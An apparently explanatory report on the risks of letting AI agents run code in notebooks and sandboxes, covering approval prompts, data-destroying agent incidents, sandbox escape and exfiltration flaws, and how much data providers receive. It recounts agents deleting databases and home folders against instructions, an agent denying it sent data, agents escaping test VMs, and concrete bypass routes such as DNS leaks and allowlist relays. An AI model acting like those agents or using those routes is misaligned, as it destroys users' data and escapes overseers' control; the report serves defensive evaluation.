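Suppose the analyst has loaded `sales.csv` into a table called `sales` and asks the agent to remove the refunds, send the finance team the total and tidy up. The agent writes this cell:

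```python
import os, requests
sales = sales[sales["amount"] > 0]
requests.post(finance_url, json={"total": float(sales["amount"].sum())})
os.remove("sales.csv")
```

The second line overwrites the table with a version that has no refunds. The third sends the total to the finance team's system. The last deletes the original file, which the model wrongly classified as unneeded.

Approval is the only control that can prevent all three effects, because it comes before the code runs. But it works only if the analyst reads to the last line and realises that the file is the only copy.

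Interrupting the kernel prevents only what the cell hasn't done yet. That helps with a cell that spends ten minutes processing thousands of files, but this one finishes in about a second. Python code can also catch the interrupt and keep running.

The analyst can at least learn what to repair by reading the cell afterwards. They can then look for a backup and, if the total was wrong, warn the finance team.

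Undo usually removes only the cell's text. The file would still be missing, the finance team would still have the total, and `sales` would still have no refunds.

Restarting the kernel and rerunning the notebook, which Snowflake also recommends, usually repairs an overwritten variable. Here the rerun would fail at the first cell, which loads a file that no longer exists. If the analyst restored the file from a backup and left the agent's cell in place, the rerun would send the total a second time and delete the file again.

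### What a click approves

When Jupyter AI prompts for permission to run a cell, a user who approves the tool call approves everything the cell does. No second prompt appears before Python runs a line that deletes a file.

The same problem arises when coding agents run shell commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that approval prompts show the command but not its effects. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever is in the script. The notebook equivalent is a cell containing only `tidy_up(sales)`, a call to a function defined forty cells earlier or in another file.

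Even when a user can read the whole command, it can do something unexpected because of what is on the disk. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about links that make one folder appear inside another. A user who approves deleting a folder may not know that it contains a link to a folder outside it.

Choosing "Don't ask again" also approves cells the model hasn't written yet. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had one covering Python or a similar interpreter. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent, since Python can start any command. Standing permission to run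 notebook cells is equally broad.

Approval also fails if code runs before the approval prompt appears. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three such flaws that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, a developer opened a stranger's project in Claude Code, and a command in the project's settings file ran before the developer could choose whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads those settings only after the user has chosen.

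### How closely people read

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rate had reached 97% by August 2026. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user might also approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to judge, though people can reject a plan for many reasons besides safety.

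An experiment by Anthropic gives a better measure of attention. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

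The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so an analyst with years of work on a laptop might be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic replacement for these prompts. Even so, a 17% catch rate is poor for people who were not yet tired, and it suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files. People who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to often approve some type of action this way (61%) as the rest (67%).

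Even among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The survey recruited volunteers online and relied on their own reports, so it can't show what caused the difference.

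Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets and private data. In a notebook, the agent's code and the action are in the same cell, so someone who reads the code carefully has a better chance of noticing a deletion than someone who reviews only finished files, though none of these studies tested that.

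Experienced users tend to stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. According to The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Anthropic found that experienced users did so about twice as often and interrupted the agent more. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as small.

Users interrupt mostly to keep the work on course. In the developer survey, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task, while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Stepping in after a deletion has started may save some of the files, but it won't retrieve a message that has already been sent.

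### Fewer requests

A sandbox on the user's machine can reduce permission requests by letting the agent act freely within set limits. Anthropic reports that its sandbox for Claude Code, which confines file writes to the project folder and turns the network off by default, cut permission prompts by 84%. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the same approach in the company's code editor, where commands run automatically without network access. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to a company figure quoted in *An AI coding agent that can't run shell commands*. Both companies counted interruptions and did not measure how many harmful actions people caught.

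Zhong and colleagues counted approval requests on 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code, whose sandbox is optional, needed 0.9 approvals per task on average. OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox by default, needed 0.4, and none when the files were inside the project. The programs differ in other ways, so the sandbox may not explain the whole gap.

The remaining requests can be just as hard to judge. In another test, the researchers gave agents routine-looking commands that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, and Codex then asked to run them outside it, showing the command but not the damage it would do. A user who approves such a request lets the harmful command run without the sandbox's protection. Zhong and colleagues also found that repeated requests of this kind lead some people to turn the sandbox off.

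Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approvals with a classifier that checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a person had approved, and missed six that people caught.

The classifier did somewhat worse on real actions. In an earlier test on 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the employee's request as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

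The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so it could assess a deletion in a cell the agent had just written. But if the agent found the function `tidy_up` in the analyst's notebook and ran `tidy_up(sales)`, the classifier could probably not determine what the function does any better than the analyst could.

### When agents have destroyed data

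In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude to write a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it afterwards. Claude decided on its own to test the script's safety and, in the process, deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's files, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a collision between variables in the test.

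In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was using Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task. The founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, that took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored with it.

Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Notebookcheck reports that the project's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them, but the agent had a key to Railway's service that allowed far more than the task required. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that Railway later told reporters it had restored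 the data.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, lost a database in a similar way. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was using Claude Code to update a new website that shared infrastructure with the school's course platform. The agent created some duplicates by mistake, tried to remove them, and deleted the platform's production database. Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

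None of these cases involved a notebook, but a cell can also delete a home directory and, if the kernel holds a key like the one at PocketOS, send the same request. Both databases were recovered because a hosting company had kept backups, whereas an analyst's laptop has a backup only if somebody set one up.

PocketOS had relied on a written rule, which the model could ignore. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, also ignored its instructions and wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that the user had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. An approval step that the model can't ignore has to be in the harness, which can hold the action until a person answers.

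A real approval step can also fail. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* retells a less well documented case in which a user asked Claude to organise packages in an old project and approved the clean-up command it proposed. The command ended in `~/`, the user's home directory, and deleted years of work.

In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss, 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took considerable effort to repair. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents, mostly because the user had approved actions automatically.

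An analyst can't count on the agent to mention the damage. In 68% of the cases where the reports showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

### An undo that covers files

Git can restore an older version of a file only if it was tracking that file. People often leave large data files untracked, and `sales.csv` may well be one of them. The agent can also delete the Git history.

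Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS to provide a more complete undo. It holds every change the agent makes in a separate area and leaves the real files as they were until the user reviews and accepts the changes. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.

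In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks with hidden damage. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it assumed the changes were part of the job, for example when a deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original. The user could still reject those changes because YoloFS hadn't applied them to the real files.

If the analyst's kernel ran on such a file system, the analyst could recover the deleted `sales.csv`. The file system couldn't recall the message to the finance team or restore the table overwritten in the kernel's memory, although the analyst could reload the table from the recovered file.

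Reading a secret can't be undone either, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't yet allowed. The question names the file and says whether the program is trying to read or change it. "May this program read your login key?" is much easier to answer than a request to run thirty lines of Python, and the answer applies to any command that tries to open the file. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on the 112 simple tasks, YoloFS asked 0.4 such questions per task, the same as Codex.

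### Limits by role in Jupyter

Many people use Jupyter on a server that a university or company runs, and its administrator might want to set limits that don't depend on each user watching the agent. For example, the administrator could let a trainee's agent read a notebook but not run it, and let an experienced analyst's agent do both.

When Jupyter AI's developers demonstrated version 3 at the Seattle meeting of Jupyter community members, it couldn't limit agents by a user's role or security group. 2i2c, which runs shared notebook servers for research and teaching, lists this among the unsolved problems as "no tool isolation yet". Version 3 has since come out. The operating system still limits each agent to what its account can do, so a trainee's agent can't open files that the trainee can't. But within that account, trainees have to use the approval prompt to reject harmful actions that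 a rule for trainees could block.

### Watching a hosted run

A fair argument for the local kernel is that a hosted run is harder to watch. In a notebook, the analyst sees each cell and its output appear, can inspect the variables between cells, and can stop the kernel when a chart looks wrong. With a hosted tool, the analyst sees only the code and output that the application displays.

In Claude Code's web version, according to InfoQ, Anthropic copies the user's project to a remote virtual machine, where Claude edits the code and runs tests. The user gets a notice when the task is finished and can then review the changes on a separate branch of the project. Willison compared this to running Claude Code with its permission checks turned off in Anthropic's container.

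Isolation can hide a run from a company's security staff too, even on the company's own computers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, and the company's monitoring software can't detect what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

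The analyst also has less to watch for, since the code can delete only the uploaded copy of `sales.csv`. Reviewing changes on a branch has an advantage over approving commands, because the user judges the actual file changes before they reach the original project. But this review can't stop messages from being sent, so if the sandbox has network access, the total reaches the finance team long before the analyst is notified that the work is done.

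## Whether isolation has held in practice

An analyst who can't count on catching a harmful cell has to rely on the boundary around the code. Since August 2025, researchers have reported ways to get through or around the boundaries of local kernels, hosted sandboxes and sandboxes on users' own machines. Most of the reports mention no real attack, and vendors have fixed most of the flaws.

### Getting into a local kernel

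A Jupyter server controls who can connect to the kernel but not what they do once connected, so an outsider who gets the token can do whatever the user can. Jupyter normally generates this token at random when the server starts and prints it in the terminal as part of a web address that the user can click to log in. The user might paste that address into a chat or a bug report without noticing that it contains the token. A user can also switch off both the token and the password, but Jupyter advises against this unless something else controls access.

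Connecting an agent to Jupyter often adds a second way to reach the kernel. Datalayer's MCP server, which lets an agent work in notebooks, holds the Jupyter token and logs in on the agent's behalf. If the MCP server doesn't require its own credential, anyone who can reach it over the network can run code in the kernel without knowing the token. A user might easily assume that the token protects the kernel from these requests too.

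Datalayer's *Security* describes how current versions address this. Since version 1.0.0, a user who runs the MCP server as a separate program and connects to it over HTTP must also set a token for the agent, unless they start the server with an option that has "insecure" in its name. The server accepts commands to stop it or connect it to a different Jupyter server only from the same computer. It also rejects these commands if they come from an outside web page, because a malicious page could otherwise use a visitor's browser to reach programs on the visitor's machine. Jupyter's login protects the MCP server when it runs as an extension inside Jupyter. If the harness communicates with the server through standard input and output, the server doesn't accept network connections.

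JupyterLab Desktop, which opens notebooks in a window connected to a server on the user's machine, can also leak that server's token. Links in a stranger's notebook normally open in a new window with no access to the server's details. In *More than just data*, Nizry found that one type of link opened in the notebook's own window instead, so the linked website could obtain the local server's address, including the token.

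The program's developers expected hostile JavaScript to run in that window, so they gave the window very few powers, but it could still report the server's address. One click in a stranger's notebook could therefore let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Nizry, of the software company SonarSource, reported the flaw on 14 August 2025, and Jupyter's developers corrected the links in JupyterLab eight days later.

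Nizry also found that an attacker could run commands on the machine of anyone who connected JupyterLab Desktop to a malicious server address. The developers never fixed the flaw. On the day of the report, they announced that the program would receive no more security fixes, and Nizry advises users to switch to another one.

The Jupyter plugin that comes with JetBrains' PyCharm had a related flaw. The editor runs a small web server in the background, which is supposed to accept sensitive requests only from trusted sites. But the plugin's notebook page would connect to any Jupyter server, including an attacker's, which could make the page run JavaScript that the editor trusted. The damage depended on which other plugins the user had. In the worst case, an attacker could run commands if the user visited a malicious website while a notebook was open in the editor. JetBrains released a fix in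 January 2026, five months after Nizry reported the flaw.

None of these attacks requires a language model, but an agent makes access to the kernel harder to control because another program now holds the token and may accept connections itself. Sandboxing the kernel, as in the Firejail recipe, would at least limit what an intruder could reach.

### Two leaks from ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs code on machines that aren't supposed to have general access to the internet. Willison (2026) found in January that Python code on these machines couldn't make web requests, but that package installers could still fetch software through OpenAI's internal services (*What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*).

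In September, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, reported that one of those services had connected containers belonging to different accounts. The containers couldn't contact each other directly, but they all used the same package store. OpenAI had apparently assumed that the store would only deliver packages, but any container could attach notes to items in it and read notes left by other containers. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers calling this "a shared clipboard".

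To get a victim's data through the clipboard, an attacker had to make the victim's ChatGPT look there for instructions, for example by sending the victim a shared conversation. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT then read the victim's email through a connected Gmail account and left it for the attacker's session to collect, while answering the victim's question as usual.

The same route could expose the conversation and the user's files, such as an uploaded `sales.csv`. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only sign the victim could see was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT recorded after reading the data.

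OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package store. The channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*. Medianet reports that Check Point also says a later break-in at Hugging Face originated in the same shared service, which would mean the weakness had at least one real victim.

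Check Point had found a different leak earlier in the year. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's container blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which turn a website's name into a numeric address. An attacker can hide small pieces of data in a lookup, which carries them out through other computers on the internet.

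Check Point's researchers demonstrated the leak with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. The patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment were then sent to the researchers' server without an approval request. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it hadn't. Check Point thinks the model didn't refuse to send the data because it operated on the assumption that the container couldn't send data out.

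The researchers could also use the channel to run commands inside the container, and the results never appeared in the chat. OpenAI told them it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

Amazon's hosted code interpreter in Bedrock AgentCore had a similar gap. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust sent data out through DNS lookups, even though the sandbox blocked general internet access. Amazon now states in its documentation that the sandbox has "limited external network access" and can perform these lookups. A customer who hasn't read this and sees only that the internet is off could easily miss the route.

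### An approved server that passed data on

The web hosting company Vercel sells a sandbox that runs each customer's code in its own Firecracker microVM and can limit the code's outbound traffic to an allowlist. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes rules that cover DNS lookups as well as ordinary connections, which should block the kind of leak that ChatGPT and Amazon had.

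In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in prizes for defeating the microVM or the network controls. When it announced the challenge, the company warned that code can escape containment without leaving the virtual machine, through a single network path that the designers overlooked.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security start-up AIR found a way past a sandbox's network filter. Code in the sandbox could abuse the way servers check digital certificates. The code contacted a server on the allowlist, which then contacted the attacker's server and passed information along. The filter didn't block this because the sandbox itself never connected to the attacker.

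The allowlist was meant to keep data from reaching any server the customer hadn't approved, and it relied on approved servers not to forward what they received. This flaw could let code send out anything it could read, such as a password or the sales table. Vercel also offers a way to keep passwords outside the microVM, which should protect the passwords but not the sales table.

AIR reported the flaw to Vercel. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley in October that Vercel needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the problem. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule that out. The flaw appeared to have existed for a long time. An analyst whose code needs no network can probably avoid the problem by approving no servers.

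### When the machine boundary failed

The leaks from ChatGPT and the AIR attack went around the boundary between the virtual machine and its host, but Vercel's challenge turned up a flaw that crossed it. The weaknesses are therefore not limited to shared services and egress rules.

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found that code inside a virtual machine could read the host's memory by sending specially made network packets. The flaw was in the host's copy of Linux, which has to handle the packets a microVM sends, so an attacker didn't need to find a flaw in Firecracker.

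Vercel confirmed that the leak worked on its live sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Each packet could leak about 32 bytes, so reading a megabyte would take roughly 31,000 packets. A host's memory may contain other customers' data, but Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. Yibelo also crashed a host and took full control of one, but only on test machines set up to match Vercel's.

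Linux's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. To exploit it, an attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine, which is hard on most computers but easy in a hosted sandbox, where any customer can run code. The maintainers have accepted a fix, although its author describes it as only a partial defence. No real attack is known. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo praises Vercel for quickly protecting its customers and warning other affected providers.

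Isolation can also fail between successive customers on the same machine. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its hosted containers could expose data that an earlier workload had left on disk. The flaw did not involve a shared package store or an egress rule. Researchers at the company Accomplish reported it, and Cloudflare has since fixed it.

Ordinary containers were vulnerable to another flaw because they share an operating-system kernel. E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* describes a 2026 Linux flaw that let code in one container affect every other container on the same host without leaving a trace on the disk. E2B says its customers were safe because their microVMs don't share a kernel. E2B has an interest in that conclusion, but it follows from the microVM design.

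AI agents escaped from test sandboxes in 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that some of them escaped from a virtual machine.

In these cases, shared services and egress rules failed more often than the virtual machine boundary, and attackers could often succeed without attacking that boundary. But it failed too, at least far enough to leak memory from a live service. Such a failure is potentially worse because one host runs many customers' sandboxes. A leak through the network mainly exposes what the affected session can reach, which may be just one table if the analyst uploaded nothing else and connected no accounts.

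### A confined agent and a trusting computer

A sandbox on the user's own computer has a different weak point. The agent and the user's other programs often share a project folder, and those programs may act on what the agent writes there.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven ways past the restrictions on four coding agents. All three work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring agents on employees' computers. In most cases, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or applied the settings in it.

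The restrictions were supposed to let the agent change the project while keeping it away from everything else. That works only if changing a project file can't trigger anything by itself. But code editors check the project folder for instructions about which Python to use, which tasks to start and which commands to run automatically, so an altered file can take effect without the user opening or running it.

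| Agent | What let the agent act outside its limits | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension that looks for Python installations | Fixed |
| Cursor | An extension that scans Git repositories | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Settings that run commands automatically | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A Git command on the list of safe commands | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a reward |
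| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Features of macOS that the sandbox had left open | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor runs | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

Google, which makes both Gemini CLI and Antigravity, lowered the severity of the two Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user, or get the user to trust a project that contained hidden instructions. That is a reasonable point about likelihood, but people who work with code routinely open projects written by strangers.

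Once a command runs outside the sandbox, it can reach much of what a local kernel can. Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer's computer often holds login keys, access to cloud accounts and open browser sessions. The analyst would face a similar risk if the kernel were confined to the sales project but PyCharm or another editor ran outside the sandbox and opened the same folder. Code in the kernel could then write a file that the editor acts on, without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

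Cohen and colleagues recommend that users explicitly approve any change an agent makes to such files, and that the programs that act on those files run under the same restrictions as the agent. Working on a private copy, as in Docker's clone mode, lets the user check the changes before the editor uses them. But the user has to recognise that an ordinary-looking settings file can start a program.

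Docker's password proxy, which is supposed to send keys only to addresses the developer has approved, also had a flaw. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that Docker recorded the approved addresses when a developer first accepted an add-on, called a kit, but didn't check them again on later runs. If an attacker published a malicious update to the kit, Docker could send the developer's key to the attacker's server without asking.

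The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. It was again in a service that the sandbox relied on, not in the microVM itself. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. Users have to install the update themselves, and SC Media advises them to review their earlier approvals and replace their keys if they notice anything suspicious.

### Why counting flaws doesn't settle it

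None of these reports shows how often real users were harmed. Researchers usually demonstrate an attack on their own accounts and machines and report what an attacker could do. The absence of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because several of the flaws would have left little for a victim to find. Docker's security logs didn't record that the proxy had added a key to a request. The ChatGPT user saw a normal answer, and AIR's attack looked like traffic to an approved server.

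The reports can't show which arrangement fails more often either, because that would require knowing how many runs each one handled and how many of those ended in a breach. The number of published flaws depends heavily on how hard people look, so a product that nobody has examined may have no published flaws. Vercel offered a large reward, and its challenge turned up the Linux flaw within weeks.

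Finding flaws is also getting easier. Yibelo's team found the flaw behind the Linux attack in three days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked its results. A rise in reports during 2026 could therefore reflect better research tools rather than weaker sandboxes.

Comparing counts of recorded escapes is especially unfair when one side is a local kernel. If a cell in an ordinary kernel deletes the analyst's home folder, Jupyter has worked as designed, and nobody publishes a vulnerability. Researchers would call the same deletion from inside a sandbox an escape, and it may get an entry in a public database. The local kernel has fewer escapes on record partly because it has no inner boundary to escape. The incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected include some of the damage agents do without escaping, but nobody knows how many runs succeeded, so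 the failure rate is unknown.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the isolation in five products on six measures, including how much of the host the code can reach, which flaws are already public and how quickly fixes arrive. It concludes that no single measure is enough for a fair comparison. The measures of design clearly distinguished microVMs, containers and systems like gVisor, but not products of the same type. The type of isolation is therefore probably a better guide to choosing a sandbox than a comparison of two vendors' lists of past flaws.

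The arrangements also differ in who has to act when a flaw is found. OpenAI closed both ChatGPT leaks for every user at once. PyCharm and Docker users had to install an update, and anyone still using JupyterLab Desktop will never get one. But a hosted customer can't repair the provider's system or easily check that a repair worked. After AIR's report, a Vercel customer could only remove servers from the allowlist, move the work elsewhere or wait.

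## Which arrangement exposes more data

An analyst's data can leave the machine even without a security breach, because the company that runs the model receives some of it during normal work and may keep it for weeks. If hostile code runs, an attacker may get some too. A set-up that sends the provider very little data can still expose all of it to an attacker.

Suppose `sales.csv` has 200,000 rows of 400 bytes each, or 80 MB. Each row is an order with the customer's name, address and a free-text comment. One comment contains a hidden instruction to send the table, and any passwords the code can find, to an outside address. The analyst asks the model for monthly revenue.

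### What the provider receives

When a hosted model runs code in a local kernel, it usually begins by printing a few rows to show what the table looks like. If it prints five rows of a 200,000-row table, the harness sends those rows, which come to 2 KB, to the model's provider. The other 199,995 rows stay on the laptop.

In a hosted run, OpenAI and Anthropic load attached files onto their machines in advance, so the provider receives the whole 80 MB table before the model prints anything. A model using the local kernel would have to print five new rows 40,000 times to disclose as much.

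The hosted model doesn't read the whole table. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) estimates that a token is roughly four bytes of English text, so the table would be about 20 million tokens, twenty times the one-million-token context window that Anthropic offers. The model reads much the same printed rows whether the code runs in your own kernel or in the provider's sandbox, but the sandbox also holds the rest of the table.

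Running code in a local kernel doesn't by itself keep data private. *Privacy and AI Assistants* (Couch and Altman, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that runs R code on clinical trial data in the user's own session, then sends the output, including confidential patient information, to the model's provider. Couch and Altman work for Posit, which makes the assistant. Jupyter AI's documentation similarly warns that its chat sends data to models run by third parties.

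Error messages can disclose data too. If a cell tries to convert the comments to numbers, Python's error message includes the text that failed to convert, which might be a customer's complaint or the hidden instruction.

An agent can also read output saved before it was connected. Datalayer's *Tools* lists what its Jupyter server lets an agent do. Reading a cell returns the cell's saved output unless the agent asks for the code alone, so a table the analyst printed last month can still go to the provider. The tool that lists kernels also returns any environment variables set in a kernel's specification, which makes the specification a bad place to store a password.

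Users also attach data, sometimes without realising they are sending it. Jupyter AI lets them drag notebook cells and files into the chat, where the agent reads them. In Positron, Posit's code editor, the chat shows the active session as an attachment. Posit says that while it is attached, the assistant can access the session's code, output and in-memory tables, which the user can hide by clicking an eye button. Databricks, which sells a hosted data platform, says its notebook agent can analyse cell outputs and read samples from tables.

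datasight's *What the AI sees* describes a tool that turns questions into database queries and sends the model only a few rows of each result. But it sends the whole conversation again with every follow-up question. If the analyst asks ten more questions, the same five rows go to the provider eleven times, or 22 KB in total. This discloses nothing new, but a sensitive value stays in the conversation until the user starts another chat.

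The local kernel loses most of its advantage on some jobs. To judge the tone of every comment, for example, the model has to read them all, wherever the code runs. If comments take up half of each row, 40 MB of comments goes to the provider.

An analyst can also expose much less data in a hosted run by uploading only the columns the task needs. Calculating monthly revenue requires only the date and the amount. At 20 bytes a row, those two columns come to 4 MB, and they contain no names or addresses. Uploading only these columns also excludes the comment with the hidden instruction.

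### Describing the table instead of printing it

Pawlak and colleagues propose a way to avoid sending any rows to the model. A program on the user's side writes a description of the table, and the model writes code from that description. In their version, the code runs in an isolated part of a browser page with no direct network access. By default, the result goes to the user but not to the model.

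In a test on a public table of 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife, the table was 1.2 MB and its description was 4,018 bytes. The description gives the range of each numeric column. For a text column, it lists all the values if there are at most 50, and otherwise gives three examples. Adding rows barely changes the description's length, so a description of the sales table might also be about 4 KB if its columns were similar.

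The description is twice the size of the five printed rows, but counting bytes can be a misleading way to measure exposure. The rows reveal everything the table contains about five orders. The description doesn't contain a complete row, but it does include some real values, such as the largest order and three of the comments. If one of those comments contains the hidden instruction, the model will read it.

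*A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026) describes a harness that keeps even those examples from the model. The analyst approves a description of the database's structure, and the harness uses it to create an empty database where a hosted model tries out queries and other tools. The harness then saves the steps that produced the chosen outputs and runs them on the private data without calling a model. If a step fails, the error message stays on the local machine. An instruction hidden in a private row can't mislead the model, because no model reads the row.

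Dahl used the harness to prepare a dataset from his own chess games. The first private run produced 3,064 rows, but the moves had unwanted quotation marks around them. The model couldn't have detected this because it had never received any of the moves. Dahl spotted the marks and asked for a correction.

Couch and Altman argue that hiding data from the model is generally the wrong approach. A model that can run any code can usually read a file even if the user didn't intend it to, and hiding the data makes the model a worse assistant. They recommend finding a provider whose contract the user trusts.

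Their first objection applies to an ordinary agent that has only been asked not to look, but not to these two designs, which keep the results from the model. The second objection is stronger, as Dahl's quotation marks show, because the user has to catch mistakes that an agent might have fixed alone. That extra work is reasonable for a monthly revenue report on a table whose columns stay the same, but it is a heavy burden during an afternoon of exploring unfamiliar data.

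### A model on the analyst's own computer

The surest way to keep printed rows from reaching a provider is to run the model locally too, because the five rows, the error messages and the attached cells all stay on the machine. datasight, for example, can use Ollama, a program that runs open models on the user's own hardware.

However, models that run locally are usually weaker. Couch and Altman wrote that in late 2025, models small enough to run on even the best laptops left "much to be desired" as agents, and open models nearly as good as the best ones needed a lot of hardware. Dahl adds that an organisation has to operate that hardware and can choose only from the models available for local use.

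Writing one short program from a description is easier than running a long analysis. Pawlak and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a laptop and gave it three such tasks, three times each. It passed every time, typically answering in 23 seconds. One of Google's hosted models failed some of the same tasks. The test was too small to rank the models, but it suggests that an analyst with simple questions may not need a hosted model.

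Running the model locally doesn't stop hostile code from sending data out, and a local model may be easier to trick. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether planted text could make agents reveal a secret. Attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and never against the larger, hosted GPT-4o. Both models are old now, and the rates depend on the attacks' wording. Still, an analyst who moves to a small local model for privacy has more reason to block the kernel's network access.

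### What the provider keeps

Providers keep the printed rows and the uploaded table for different lengths of time. A customer can sometimes get a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider still receives the data but doesn't store prompts or responses after answering.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud say they don't train models on data from their developer and business services without the customer's permission. The current terms for these services are in OpenAI's guide to its data controls, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Consumer apps can have different rules.

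| Provider | Printed rows | Uploaded table | Hosted run under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Code Interpreter | At least 30 days by default; abuse logs for up to 30 days | In the container until it expires; in the file store until deletion or a set expiry date | Covers the conversation but not the file store |
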